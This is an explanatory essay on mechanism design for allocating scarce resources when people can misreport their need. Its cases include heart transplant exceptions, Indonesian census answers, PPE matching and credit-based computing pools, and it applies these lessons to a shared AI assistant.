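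*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* notes that people whose heart muscle is too stiff or too thick, or who were born with a heart defect, generally don't benefit from the treatments that earn a higher status. Most were Status 4 when they joined the list but tended to be Status 2 by the time they received a heart, apparently because of balloon pumps. In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, made qualifying for Status 2 with a balloon pump depend more on whether doctors had tried drugs first.

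Centres can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria but may be just as ill. The share of candidates with exceptions rose by 12 percentage points after the change, although the new system was meant to reduce it. In *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found that 11,508 of the 30,369 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025 had at least one request. Regional boards approved 96.9% of requests.

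Patients get the higher status as soon as their centre applies, and the board reviews the request later. About 26% of patients with requests received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The board later denied 174 of these requests. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 163 of the 174 recipients passed a total of 11,374 other candidates in the queue, though at most 163 of those candidates could have received the hearts.

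Some of these changes have innocent explanations. The use of mechanical devices was already increasing before 2018, which was one reason for the new rules. Exceptions also help patients whom the categories fit badly, such as those whose immune systems would reject most donor hearts. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* finds that patients with exceptions in the top two categories died less often while waiting than others in the same category. But they died much more often than patients in the lower categories, so their category was roughly right.

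The new system may also have saved lives. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* policy changes reports that deaths among the most urgent patients on the waiting list fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. This drop is hard to interpret because moving healthier patients into the top group would also lower its death rate.

Ahn and colleagues recommend reviewing exceptions before patients receive the higher status. They suggest starting with a risk score that relies mainly on blood tests and is less sensitive to a doctor's choice of treatment. Only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received their request, which suggests that few would die during a review. A national board that reviews liver exceptions in advance has also approved fewer requests since 2019 and made faster decisions, with no effect on deaths among waiting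 patients.

### Indonesian households and their televisions

Indonesia's government uses households' possessions to estimate how poor they are, as Colombia's did, but it has never published its formula. In 2015 it ran a census of 25 million households to decide who would receive benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary the census questions at random across all 34 provinces (*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, 2020). In some provinces, census takers asked whether households had a flat-screen television, and in others they asked how many rooms the home had. Separately, they asked about SIM cards for mobile phones in some provinces and modern toilets in others.

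About six months later, a different government survey asked households everywhere about all four. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one. The other questions had no detectable effect, and the effect on televisions had disappeared after another year.

Television sales didn't fall. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that sales would have had to drop by 61% to explain the decline in reported ownership, and they attribute at least 96% of that decline to misreporting.

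This evidence is more encouraging about people's behaviour than about their honesty. Households misreported their televisions even in a survey that had no effect on their benefits. The experiment doesn't measure how many households lied in the census, where they had more to gain.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that results differ between questions because people can cover a television with a cloth but can't easily hide a room or a toilet from a visitor. SIM cards are also easy to hide, but nearly everyone has them, so owning one doesn't make a household look rich.

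### Making people apply in person

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) found in 400 Indonesian villages that a small burden can discourage people who don't need help from applying. The programme paid poor families an average of $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households they thought might be poor and enrolled those that passed a test of their possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and take the same test. Officials then visited most of those who passed to check their answers. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and travel.

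| | Officials visit | People apply |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% who received benefits | 7% | 16% |
| Richest half who received benefits | 2.5% | 1% |

Beneficiaries spent 21% less per head in the villages where people had to apply than in the other villages. Among households at the 5th percentile of spending, 61% applied, compared with 10% at the 95th percentile. Alatas and colleagues conclude that richer households mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test.

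The same reasoning can apply to an assistant. Suppose extra help would save either Ana or Ben 120 minutes, but to get it they must fill in a ten-minute form that a manager then checks. Ana needs the help and has an 80% chance of approval, so applying would save her 96 minutes on average, and she applies. Ben has only a 5% chance, so applying would save him 6 minutes on average, less time than the form takes, and he doesn't apply. Without the check, Ben would gain as much as Ana, so the form wouldn't stop him.

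Making the form longer wouldn't help. A 30-minute form would still deter only Ben, but it would take Ana another 20 minutes. A 100-minute form would deter them both. In the villages, Alatas and colleagues varied the distance to the registration site. When the site was about 1.6 kilometres further away, the share of households that applied fell by 5.8 percentage points, with no sign that the remaining applicants were poorer.

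Burdens can also deter the people who most need help. In an earlier version of the study, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, Alatas and colleagues point out that a rich person loses more money by spending an hour applying, but a poor person may lose more welfare. Richer people may also have faster transport. In an office, a form that takes Ana ten minutes might take two hours for Maya, who is blind, if it doesn't work with her screen reader. Maya would give up even with the same 80% chance of approval, because she would spend 120 minutes to gain 96 on average.

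Of the households near the bottom of the scale, 61% applied and 39% didn't. Applying in person worked better than the usual procedure, but still only 16% of the poorest 5% received benefits.

### When gaming is likely

Four conditions make gaming more likely: people know the formula, a small change in the score makes a big difference, false information is easy to produce, and the person assessing need gains from rating it high.

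| Condition | Colombia after 1997 | US heart transplants | Indonesia's census | A shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula | Yes, to officials | Yes | No | Users can learn it by trial and error |
| Sharp threshold | Yes | Yes, between categories | Yes, but households can't see it | Depends on the design |
| Cheap falsification | Yes, for officials | Exceptions are easier than devices | Yes for televisions, no for rooms | Yes, unless it checks claims |
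| Assessor who gains | Yes, if it wins votes | Yes | No clear sign of it | Usually not, but a manager might |

Keeping the rules secret would protect an assistant less well than it protects Indonesia's census. An Indonesian household answers the census questions once every three or four years, while an office worker might make 20 requests a day. If requests that mention a client get faster answers, staff will soon notice and tell one another.

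An assistant can give slightly more effort for each extra point of need instead of moving some requests into an "urgent" category. Removing the sharp threshold reduces the reward for a small lie by people near it, but it gives everyone else a reason to exaggerate too. Ben, for example, gained from exaggerating under proportional division, which has no threshold.

Falsification is the condition that most clearly applies to an assistant, because typing "urgent" takes no effort. Instead of relying on that word, the assistant could look for a deadline in a shared calendar or a contract. Staff could still move a date in the calendar, but a contract that a client has signed would be harder to change.

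An assistant usually has no stake in whether Ana or Ben goes first. Personal agents arguing for each of them would have one, and so would managers who certify the urgency of their own teams' work. Those managers would be in much the same position as the transplant centres, so someone outside the team should check their claims.

The assistant could still help with urgent requests immediately and check the deadlines afterwards. If a deadline turns out to be false, an office can deduct the effort from next week's budget, whereas a review board can't take back a transplanted heart. The assistant could also look for suspicious patterns, such as a cluster of deadlines just inside a 24-hour limit for priority. With only three users, however, a few real emergencies could produce the same pattern.

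## Self-reported need for pandemic medical supplies

An assistant can check a claimed deadline against a calendar, but some planners can check almost none of the claims they receive. In March 2020, as American hospitals ran short of masks and gowns, volunteers launched a website, GetUsPPE, to send them donated personal protective equipment. Its first form asked only what supplies people needed and where they were. *Begging for Thermometers, Body Bags, and Gowns* (Schlanger, 2020) reports that more than 7,000 responses arrived within three weeks. The group couldn't supply everyone, so it sent a second survey asking how long each facility's stock would last.

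In April, GetUsPPE began using an algorithm to match donors with facilities. The algorithm allocated all the available donations while keeping the distance they travelled as short as possible (Bala, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic matching of personal protective equipment donations with healthcare facilities*). A facility could get less than it requested but not more, except for some small donations. The algorithm gave no priority to facilities that had run out.

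Suppose a donor has 500 masks. A clinic 10 miles away needs 200, and a nursing home 30 miles away needs 300. If both report their needs honestly, both get everything they need. If the clinic asks for 500 instead, the algorithm sends it all 500 because it is closer, and the nursing home gets none.

GetUsPPE asked facilities to request no more than a week's supply of each item, but relied on them to work out how much that was. It received more than 21,000 requests in its first year. In *PPE needs in the United States during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, Rubashkin, Purzycki and colleagues (2023) looked for duplicates, which made up about 1.2% of the early requests, and checked whether a sample of facilities were the type they claimed to be. Neither check would detect that a clinic had asked for twice as many masks as it needed.

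None of this shows that facilities lied to GetUsPPE. Some staff even had a reason to keep quiet, since hospitals had reportedly fired or threatened workers who spoke publicly about shortages. State governments drew more suspicion. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, *COVID-19* (2021), for concerns that states may have requested more than they needed, and that unreliable figures made it harder to send supplies where they were needed most. According to Fierce Healthcare, federal officials had already told GAO in 2020 that states overestimated their needs, but these officials were responding to complaints about their own performance from governors and mayors.

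A hospital can also overestimate its need without lying. If it is equally likely to need 200 or 400 gowns next week, each gown beyond the first 200 has a 50% chance of being used. Requesting all 400 makes sense if a missing gown is worse than a spare one.

### A menu of amounts

Salamat and colleagues study how a planner can allocate supplies without prices or reliable checks on need. In their model, the planner has a limited supply and visits recipients one at a time. It knows how common different levels of need are, but only each recipient knows their own need. At each visit, the planner announces how much it will give for each possible report. The recipient then reports a need between 0 and 1 and receives the corresponding amount, which the planner can't take back.

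If a recipient needs *d* and gets *x*, the benefit to them is

min(*x*, *d*) − *α* × max(*x* − *d*, 0)

where *α* is the penalty for each unit of excess. For example, someone who needs 0.4 and gets 0.6 uses 0.4 and has 0.2 too much. With a penalty of 1, their benefit is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The planner measures outcomes by fill rate, the share of a person's true need that it meets, capped at 100%. At each visit, it compares the current recipient's fill rate with the expected result for the people still waiting, and aims to make the lower of the two as high as possible on average.

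The main theorem is that honesty is everyone's best choice if and only if the rule works like a fixed menu, from which each recipient gets the amount they like best. Recipients can get any amount on the menu by making the report that leads to it, so they would lie if an honest report brought them anything other than their favourite. Whatever its idea of fairness, the planner can decide what to put on the menu but can't stop recipients from getting the amount they prefer.

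Suppose the menu has only two amounts, 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who needs an amount in between has to choose between too little and too much. If *a* is the smaller amount and *b* the larger, they are indifferent when their need is

(*a* + *αb*) / (1 + *α*)

With a penalty of 1, this cutoff is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. With a penalty of 0.25, it is (0.2 + 0.15)/1.25 = 0.28. A person who needs 0.3 therefore takes 0.2 when the penalty is 1, but takes 0.6 and wastes half of it when the penalty is 0.25. As the penalty approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 0.2, and almost everyone who needs more than 0.2 takes 0.6.

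### When a cap is best

Under a cap rule, people get exactly what they ask for, up to a maximum. For the last recipient, the best rule is always a cap equal to whatever is left.

Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two recipients, a cap is also best for the first one if the penalty for excess is low enough. The threshold depends on how needs are distributed. If large needs are at least as common as small ones, up to the amount the planner has, a cap is best for any penalty up to 1. If the frequency of needs instead falls in a straight line as they get larger, reaching zero at a need of 1, and the planner has 0.5 units, their formula guarantees this only for penalties up to 0.75.

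Gaps in the menu waste supplies when people don't much mind having too much. If the menu offers only 0.2 and 0.6, and the penalty for excess is 0.25, everyone who needs between 0.28 and 0.6 takes 0.6. If the planner adds all the amounts in between, they take only what they need and leave more for the next person.

A gap in the menu can help when the penalty is high. In one of the paper's examples, the planner has 0.45 units and the penalty is 10. The first recipient probably needs either about 0.15 or about 0.5, and the second usually needs about 0.85. The best cap is 0.169, which gives the planner an average score of about 0.35. A menu that offers any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, raises the average to about 0.37.

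If the first recipient needs 0.15, the cap gives them all of it and leaves the second with an expected fill rate of about 37%. Under the other menu, the first recipient takes 0.071, which gives them a fill rate of 47% and the second an expected fill rate of about 46%. The first recipient doesn't take 0.176 because the penalty on the 0.026 they don't need would be 0.26, more than the whole amount is worth to them. They do take 0.176 if they need 0.5. The high penalty lets the planner offer a larger amount that only recipients with large needs want.

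The proof for caps doesn't carry over directly to three or more recipients. For those cases, Salamat and colleagues restrict the menu to evenly spaced amounts and give an efficient method for finding the best one. The result gets closer to the true optimum as the spacing shrinks.

### The cost of ignoring exaggeration

Salamat and colleagues also simulated three recipients under 1,440 combinations of supply, need and penalty. They started with the rule that would be best if everyone were honest, then let all three report whatever suited them. Exaggeration lowered the planner's score by an average of 36.4 points out of 100 when the supply was 40% of expected need, and by 34 points when it was 60%.

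The losses were smaller when supplies were very scarce, because the planner limited even people who claimed a great deal, so they gained little by exaggerating. The losses were also smaller when supplies were plentiful, because everyone got what they needed anyway.

Switching to the best truthful rule recovered some of the loss. With a penalty of 0.1, it raised the score by 12 points when needs were fairly similar and by 7.9 points when they varied widely. The simulations assume that everyone exaggerates whenever it benefits them, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a group with many honest people. Salamat and colleagues leave such mixed groups for future research.

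### One cap for everyone

If everyone makes their request at the same time, the planner doesn't have to guess where to set the cap. The uniform rule, which Yves Sprumont analysed in 1991, raises a common cap until the supply runs out. Suppose there are 12 boxes of gowns, and a clinic needs 2, a nursing home needs 5 and a hospital needs 8:

| Claims by the clinic, nursing home and hospital | Cap | Boxes they get |
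|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 (all honest) | 5 | 2, 5 and 5 |
| 2, 5 and 20 (hospital exaggerates) | 5 | 2, 5 and 5 |
| 2, 4 and 8 (nursing home asks for too little) | 6 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| 6, 5 and 8 (clinic exaggerates) | 4 | 4, 4 and 4 |

The hospital gains nothing by claiming 20 boxes, whereas proportional division would reward the same lie.

A cap is close to a fixed entitlement. Equal shares would give each recipient 4 boxes, but the clinic can use only 2, so the uniform rule gives its other 2 to the other recipients. Like the spending limits at Tesla and Walmart, the cap restricts only people with large needs, however important those needs are. The hospital is 3 boxes short even if it has the sickest patients.

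When requests arrive one at a time, the planner has to set the cap from a forecast. Suppose the hospital comes first, then the nursing home, then the clinic. With a cap of 6 boxes, they get 6, 5 and 1, and the clinic goes short because it came last. With a cap of 4, they get 4, 4 and 2, and 2 boxes are left over.

### Users who don't mind getting too much

In the last row of the table, the clinic exaggerates and gets 2 boxes it doesn't need, and each of the others gets one fewer. If spare boxes are a nuisance, the clinic has a reason to be honest. If they aren't, exaggerating can neither help nor hurt it. Everyone may then claim the maximum just to be safe, and the cap then gives everyone an equal share.

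Most users of an AI assistant, like Ben in the first example, lose nothing by getting too much help. A user who reserves five hours of an agent's time and needs only two can usually ignore the rest. Excess help is sometimes a burden, though, such as when the assistant produces a 40-page report that someone has to read.

The assistant could take 15 minutes off next week's allowance for every hour that someone reserves and doesn't use, which is a penalty of 0.25. Ben would lose 45 minutes by reserving five hours for a two-hour job. This wouldn't stop people from padding a request when they are unsure. Someone who is equally likely to need two or four hours should still reserve four, just as the hospital should request 400 gowns.

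An assistant can often avoid the problem by working in small steps and stopping when the job is done. This is harder with masks delivered by the truckload. Users could still invent extra work to fill the time, and an assistant can't always tell when a job such as research is finished.

The model also assumes that each recipient makes only one report, but an assistant's users come back every day, and the assistant may use their past claims to predict what they will need. Ben might then exaggerate today so that the assistant sets a higher cap tomorrow. An office could prevent this by basing its forecasts on the work people finished rather than the time they requested.

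### A lottery near the cutoff

A cap doesn't help with things that can't be divided, such as ventilators or overnight computing slots. An alternative is to rank people by need and serve those at the top. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models what happens when people can raise their scores by spending effort or money. The planner wants people with high true scores to get the items, but also cares about everyone's welfare, which is reduced by what they spend on exaggeration.

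Suppose 100 hospitals each want one of 50 ventilators, and their true need scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each hospital gains 1 unit of value from a ventilator and loses 0.05 units for each point it adds to its score, perhaps because it has to produce misleading paperwork. It would therefore be willing to add up to 20 points to get a ventilator.

If the planner serves the 50 highest scores, a true score just above 50 isn't enough, because hospitals below 50 would inflate theirs to match it. The score needed to win rises to 70, so hospitals with true scores between 50 and 70 inflate theirs to 70, while those below 50 find it too expensive. The same 50 hospitals win as if everyone had been honest, but they spend a total of 10 on exaggeration, a fifth of what the ventilators are worth.

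The planner could instead use a lottery for scores between 40 and 60, with the chance of winning rising steadily from zero at 40 to 100% at 60. Every hospital scoring above 60 would get a ventilator. Within the lottery range, an extra point would raise a hospital's chance by five percentage points. That increase is worth 0.05, exactly what the hospital loses by adding the point, so no hospital would gain by exaggerating.

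| True score | Average benefit under strict ranking, after costs | Average benefit with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 60 to 70 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Above 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 100 hospitals | 40 | 50 |

No group is worse off on average. Hospitals with true scores between 50 and 60 are no longer certain to win, but they save more on exaggeration than they lose in the lottery. The allocation becomes slightly less accurate, with the winners' average true score falling from 75 to 74.7. The lottery is worthwhile here because it removes the reward for exaggerating, whereas Broome recommended weighted lotteries because they are fair to people with weaker claims.

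Li and Qiu prove that, in large enough groups with plenty of items, the best rule always includes a lottery for people with scores around the cutoff. Just above that range, it may be best to rank people strictly and accept that they will exaggerate. Using a lottery to reduce exaggeration without eliminating it is never optimal. When there is one item and very many applicants, the lottery covers a narrow range of scores near the top.

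All of this works only if hospitals lose something by making false claims. In the ventilator example, the lottery covers 20 points because a hospital loses the equivalent of a twentieth of the prize for each point it exaggerates. If it lost only a hundredth per point, the lottery would have to cover the whole scale from 0 to 100. If it lost nothing, every hospital would have to get the same 50% chance, regardless of need.

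Typing "urgent" is free, so an assistant would have to require evidence that is expensive to fake but that honest users already have.

### Checking claims at a cost

A planner that can verify claims may still not want to check every one. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a planner with one item that everyone wants. Each person knows how valuable it would be for the planner to give it to them. The planner can find out the truth about any of them, but each check has a cost. The best rule favours one person:

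1. Before hearing any claims, the planner chooses a favoured person and a threshold.
2. Everyone reports their value, and the planner subtracts the cost of checking that person.
3. If nobody except the favoured person has a result above the threshold, the favoured person gets the item without a check.
4. Otherwise, the planner checks whoever has the highest result, which may be the favoured person. They get the item if they told the truth and go without it if they lied.

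Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want the same overnight computing slot. Each person's job is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, each check reduces the total value by 1.25, and Ana is the favoured person. The best threshold is 3.75 after subtracting 1.25 for the check, so Ben or Chloe must report more than 5 to trigger one. If Ben's job is worth exactly 5, checking is no better than giving Ana the slot unchecked, which yields 5 on average. The more valuable of Ana's and Ben's jobs is worth 6.25 on average, which also leaves 5 after subtracting the 1.25.

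If Ben reports 4 and Chloe reports 2, Ana gets the slot even if her job is worth only 3. If Ben reports 8, Ana reports 6 and Chloe reports 2, the assistant checks Ben's claim and gives him the slot if it is true.

The rule is strategy-proof. Ben and Chloe can't get the slot without passing a check, so exaggerating never wins it for them. Ana can get it without a check, but only when the others' reports are low, and she can't affect what they report.

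Over many nights, giving the slot to someone without checking would produce an average value of 5. Always checking the highest claim would average 6.25 after subtracting the value lost to checks, and favouring Ana averages about 6.41. The gain over constant checking is small here because each check loses fairly little value. If each check lost 5 or more, Ana would get the slot every time.

Ana has a fixed entitlement to the slot, which Ben or Chloe can override by proving a strong enough need. When everyone is alike, the average value is the same whoever is favoured, so an office could favour a different person each week. When people differ only in how hard their claims are to verify, the rule in this example favours the person whose claims are hardest to verify, which might encourage people to keep poor records.

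This approach suits an assistant better than relying on a natural penalty for excess or a heavy penalty for lying. But the assistant has to finish checking before it gives out the slot, whereas boards reviewed some heart patients' exceptions only after the transplant. It must also be able to establish the truth. A contract can prove a deadline, but no document can prove that Ben's job is worth 8. Checking also uses some of the effort that people are competing for, so a ten-minute check makes more sense for an overnight job than for a five-minute question.

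## Shared computing pools in which people lend their share

Sometimes the people competing for computing capacity also own it. Three research groups might each buy a server and pool them because their busy weeks fall at different times. Each group's server is its endowment, the part of the pool that belongs to it before sharing. An office could treat an AI assistant the same way by giving each person two hours of the assistant's time a day and letting people lend whatever they don't need.

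Demand for computing varies enough to make lending worthwhile. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) analysed usage records from Google and the cloud database company Snowflake. For 40–70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average, and some users' demand changed by a factor of 17 within minutes.

### Max-min fairness

If each group uses only its own server, no group gains by lying about its needs, but a server sits idle whenever its owner has no work. Max-min fairness uses this idle capacity by making the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than they ask for. When all endowments are equal, this is the uniform rule, which sets the same cap for everyone. For example, if three groups own one server each and want 0, 2 and 2 servers, they get 0, 1.5 and 1.5. A group gets half a server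 by using one for half the week. When endowments differ, max-min fairness applies to the amount each group gets per server it owns.

In *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (2018), Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues proved that max-min fairness is Pareto efficient and strategy-proof if the pool applies it separately in each round. It also satisfies the sharing incentive, which means each group does at least as well in the pool as it would with its endowment alone. A group that asks for no more than its endowment always gets everything it asks for, so lending a server this week doesn't weaken the group's claim to it next week.

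These results assume that a group has no use for spare capacity. Suppose two groups own one server each. One has urgent work for two servers, and the other has no urgent work but could use its own server to double-check old results. Efficiency requires giving both servers to the first group. The second group would then have done better alone, and it can get its server back by claiming to have urgent work. Freeman and colleagues prove that an efficient rule here can be neither strategy-proof nor satisfy the sharing incentive. They propose a strategy-proof rule that guarantees each participant at least half of what they would have had alone. In their simulations, everyone got at least 98%. An assistant's users may well have minor uses for spare capacity too, because they can always ask for another draft.

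### A lender who is never repaid

Lenders can fare badly in a pool even when their spare capacity is worthless to them. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three participants, who could be the astronomy, biology and chemistry groups. Each owns one server and wants a total of six servers over three weeks.

| Group | Servers wanted each week | Servers received under max-min fairness | Total | Total without a pool |
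|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Biology | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling raises the total from 7 to 9 by using chemistry's idle server, but chemistry gets none of the increase. The sharing incentive still holds, because chemistry does no worse than it would have alone. In the third week all three groups want more than they own, and the rule splits the servers equally because it doesn't account for the first two weeks.

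The gap can be much wider in a larger pool. Vuppalapati and colleagues show that among *n* users with the same average demand, one can receive more than another by a factor proportional to *n*. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) describes the same problem in the rules that computer systems use to share several resources at once.

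### Rules that remember past use

Dynamic max-min fairness equalises running totals instead of each week's allocations. At the start of the third week, astronomy and biology have had 3 servers each and chemistry has had none, so chemistry gets all 3 that week and each finishes with 3.

Karma, the scheduler that Vuppalapati and colleagues designed, guarantees each user a set fraction of their endowment. The rest goes into a common pool, along with any guaranteed capacity that its owner doesn't need. Users receive free credits for what they put into the common pool, and earn another credit for each unit of their guaranteed capacity that someone borrows. They pay one credit for each unit they take from the pool. When the pool can't satisfy everyone, the next unit goes to whoever has the most credits. The credits only determine priority, and everyone starts with so many that nobody runs out.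 (A separate mechanism, also called karma, has people bid credits for what they want.)

Suppose Karma guarantees half of each endowment and the three groups start with 10 credits each. After two weeks, chemistry has 12 credits and the others have 9 each. In the third week, each group gets its guaranteed half server and chemistry gets the remaining 1.5, so chemistry's final total is 2 and the others' are 3.5 each. With no guarantee, Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness and the totals are equal. A larger guarantee protects people on a busy day but leaves less capacity to repay lenders.

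Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule called LendRecoup. Each group starts with zero credits, gains one for each unit it lends and loses one for each it borrows. Its credit-adjusted endowment is its endowment plus its credits, or zero if that is negative. When capacity is short, the rule first meets each group's demand up to its credit-adjusted endowment. If it can't do that for everyone, it divides the capacity in proportion to endowments within those limits. Anything left over goes to the groups with the lowest totals relative to their endowments. After two weeks, chemistry has 2 credits and the others have −1 each. The three groups' credit-adjusted endowments are 3, 0 and 0, so chemistry gets all three servers.

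LendRecoup and dynamic max-min fairness give the same result here, but they can differ sharply. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three groups own three servers each. For nine days they want 1, 2 and 6 servers and get them, so the first group lends two servers a day, the second lends one, and the third borrows three. On the tenth day they want 9, 9 and 6.

| Rule | Servers on day 10 | Totals over ten days |
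|---|---|---|
| No pool | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 21, 30 |
| Max-min fairness each day | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 21, 57 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 9, 0, 0 | 18, 18, 54 |
| Karma with half guaranteed | 6, 1.5, 1.5 | 15, 19.5, 55.5 |
| LendRecoup | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 13.5, 22.5, 54 |

The second group has lent a server every day, yet under dynamic max-min fairness it gets nothing on the day it needs more. It ends up with 18 instead of the 21 it would have had alone. Karma reduces this loss but does not remove it. Both rules favour the group that has received least, here the first. LendRecoup bases its allocation on who has lent and who has borrowed, so it divides the servers between the two lenders and gives the borrower none.

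### Credit fairness

LendRecoup satisfies a condition that Zahedi and Freeman call credit fairness. Under this condition, people who have lent capacity should be able to get it back before any borrower receives more than their own due.

To state this precisely, let *e* be a participant's endowment, *d* their reported demand in a round and *a* the amount they receive. They use the smaller of *a* and *d*. A rule is credit fair if it is possible to give each participant a credit balance *c*, starting at zero, that always meets five conditions:

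1. Someone who uses less than *e* loses no credits and gains at most the difference. Someone who uses more than *e* gains no credits and loses at most the difference. Someone who uses exactly *e* keeps the same balance.
2. If the other participants together use more than they own, this participant gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
3. The total number of credits never rises.
4. Each participant receives at least *d* or *e* + min(0, *c*), whichever is smaller. People who owe nothing can therefore always have their endowment, and people in debt give up at most what they owe.
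5. If anyone receives more than their credit-adjusted endowment, everyone else must receive either their full demand or at least *e* + *c*.

Applying max-min fairness separately each week breaks the fifth condition. In the third week, astronomy's credit-adjusted endowment is 0 and chemistry's is 3, but each receives one server.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that any credit-fair and Pareto-efficient rule also satisfies the sharing incentive. Under such a rule, participants who want their full endowment receive less only if they are in debt, and they never give up more than they owe. What they borrowed earlier therefore at least makes up for the loss.

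Credit fairness doesn't require any sharing. If every group keeps its own server every week, nobody lends anything, so nobody is waiting for repayment.

### Why no rule has every property

Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no anonymous rule can be strategy-proof, credit fair and Pareto efficient at once. A rule is anonymous if it depends only on people's endowments and reports, and not on who they are. The proof uses three groups with one server each and five rounds:

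| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy wants | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Biology wants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Chemistry wants | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Astronomy gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Astronomy gets if it claims 0 in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

If everyone is honest, biology borrows chemistry's server in the first round. In the second round, astronomy and chemistry both want two servers, and chemistry gets biology's idle one because it is owed a server. This repays biology's debt. Astronomy then lends its server to chemistry twice. In the last round, astronomy is owed two servers and biology owes nothing, so biology keeps its own server and astronomy gets the other two.

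Now suppose astronomy falsely claims to need nothing in the first round. Biology borrows two servers, one from each of the others. In the second round, astronomy and chemistry have made identical reports, so an anonymous rule must give them 1.5 servers each. Biology still owes one server when the fifth and last round begins, so astronomy can take all three. By lying, astronomy gives up one server in the first round but gains half a server in the second and a whole one in the fifth.

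A mechanism can satisfy any two of the three properties. Max-min fairness in each round is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, letting each person keep their own server is strategy-proof and credit fair, and LendRecoup is credit fair and Pareto efficient.

| Rule | Pareto efficient | Strategy-proof | Sharing incentive | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their endowment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
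| Max-min fairness each round | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma with a partial guarantee | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma with a full guarantee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the proof, astronomy lies by understating its demand, whereas Ben claimed more than he needed. Understating is risky because it helps only if astronomy can predict what the others will want. For Karma with no guarantee, Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that exaggerating can never raise a user's useful total. Understating can raise it by at most half, and a user who guesses the others' demands wrongly can end up with much less than honesty would have brought, as little as a sixth when there are ten users.

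Zahedi and Freeman prove that under LendRecoup, nobody can gain in the current round by lying in it. This is a weaker guarantee because it ignores effects on later rounds, and they leave open whether another rule could do better.

### Tests with real demand

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma with 100 Snowflake users whose demand for memory changed from second to second. Karma and max-min fairness both used about 95% of the memory. The best-off user received four times as much memory as the worst-off under max-min fairness, compared with 1.5 times as much under Karma.

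In another test, some users always asked for at least their full share, whether they needed it or not. If they had reported their needs honestly, they would have earned credits by lending, and the proportion of their demand that Karma met would have risen by 17–60%. This is an advantage over the simple uniform rule, under which people who don't mind a surplus lose nothing by asking for too much.

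Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in 50 simulations, each with 50 participants and 500 rounds. They took demand from a Google computing cluster's 2011 records and set each participant's endowment equal to their average demand.

| Rule | Participants worse off than alone | Worst-off participant's result compared with being alone | Lowest total as a share of the highest, adjusted for endowments |
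|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness each round | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 35.8% | 96% | 40% |
| Karma with half guaranteed | 36.5% | 96% | 39% |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 100% | 26% |

All four rules are Pareto efficient, so they use the same amount of capacity and differ only in who gets it. Dynamic max-min fairness and Karma produce the most equal totals, but they leave more than a third of participants worse off than if they had stayed out of the pool. The losses are small, about 4% for the worst-off participant. LendRecoup avoids these losses and still produces much more equal totals than max-min fairness applied separately in each round. In the simulations, everyone reports honestly, so the results don't measure how much people would gain by lying.

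The choice between these rules depends partly on whether people can leave. Research groups that own their servers can withdraw them, so a pool that leaves a third of the groups worse off may break up. Employees who share an assistant usually can't take their share elsewhere, and their employer might accept a few small losses in exchange for more equal totals.

But an employee whose last day is Friday could borrow everyone's spare hours all week and never repay them. The office could prevent this by limiting how much people can borrow near the end of a contract.

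None of these rules depends on how important anyone's work is. If Chloe has lent ten hours, she can reclaim them to plan a holiday while Ana is trying to meet a client's deadline. Ana may also have no credits, because someone who is always busy never has hours to lend. The rules adjust to changes in how many hours people want, but they treat all the hours a person wants as equally valuable to that person.

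### Budgets that come from endowments

A pool could replace loan tracking with a market where people sell what they own for artificial credits and use the credits to buy what they want. People who own more valuable things would have larger budgets. But Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, found that such a market may have no equilibrium prices.

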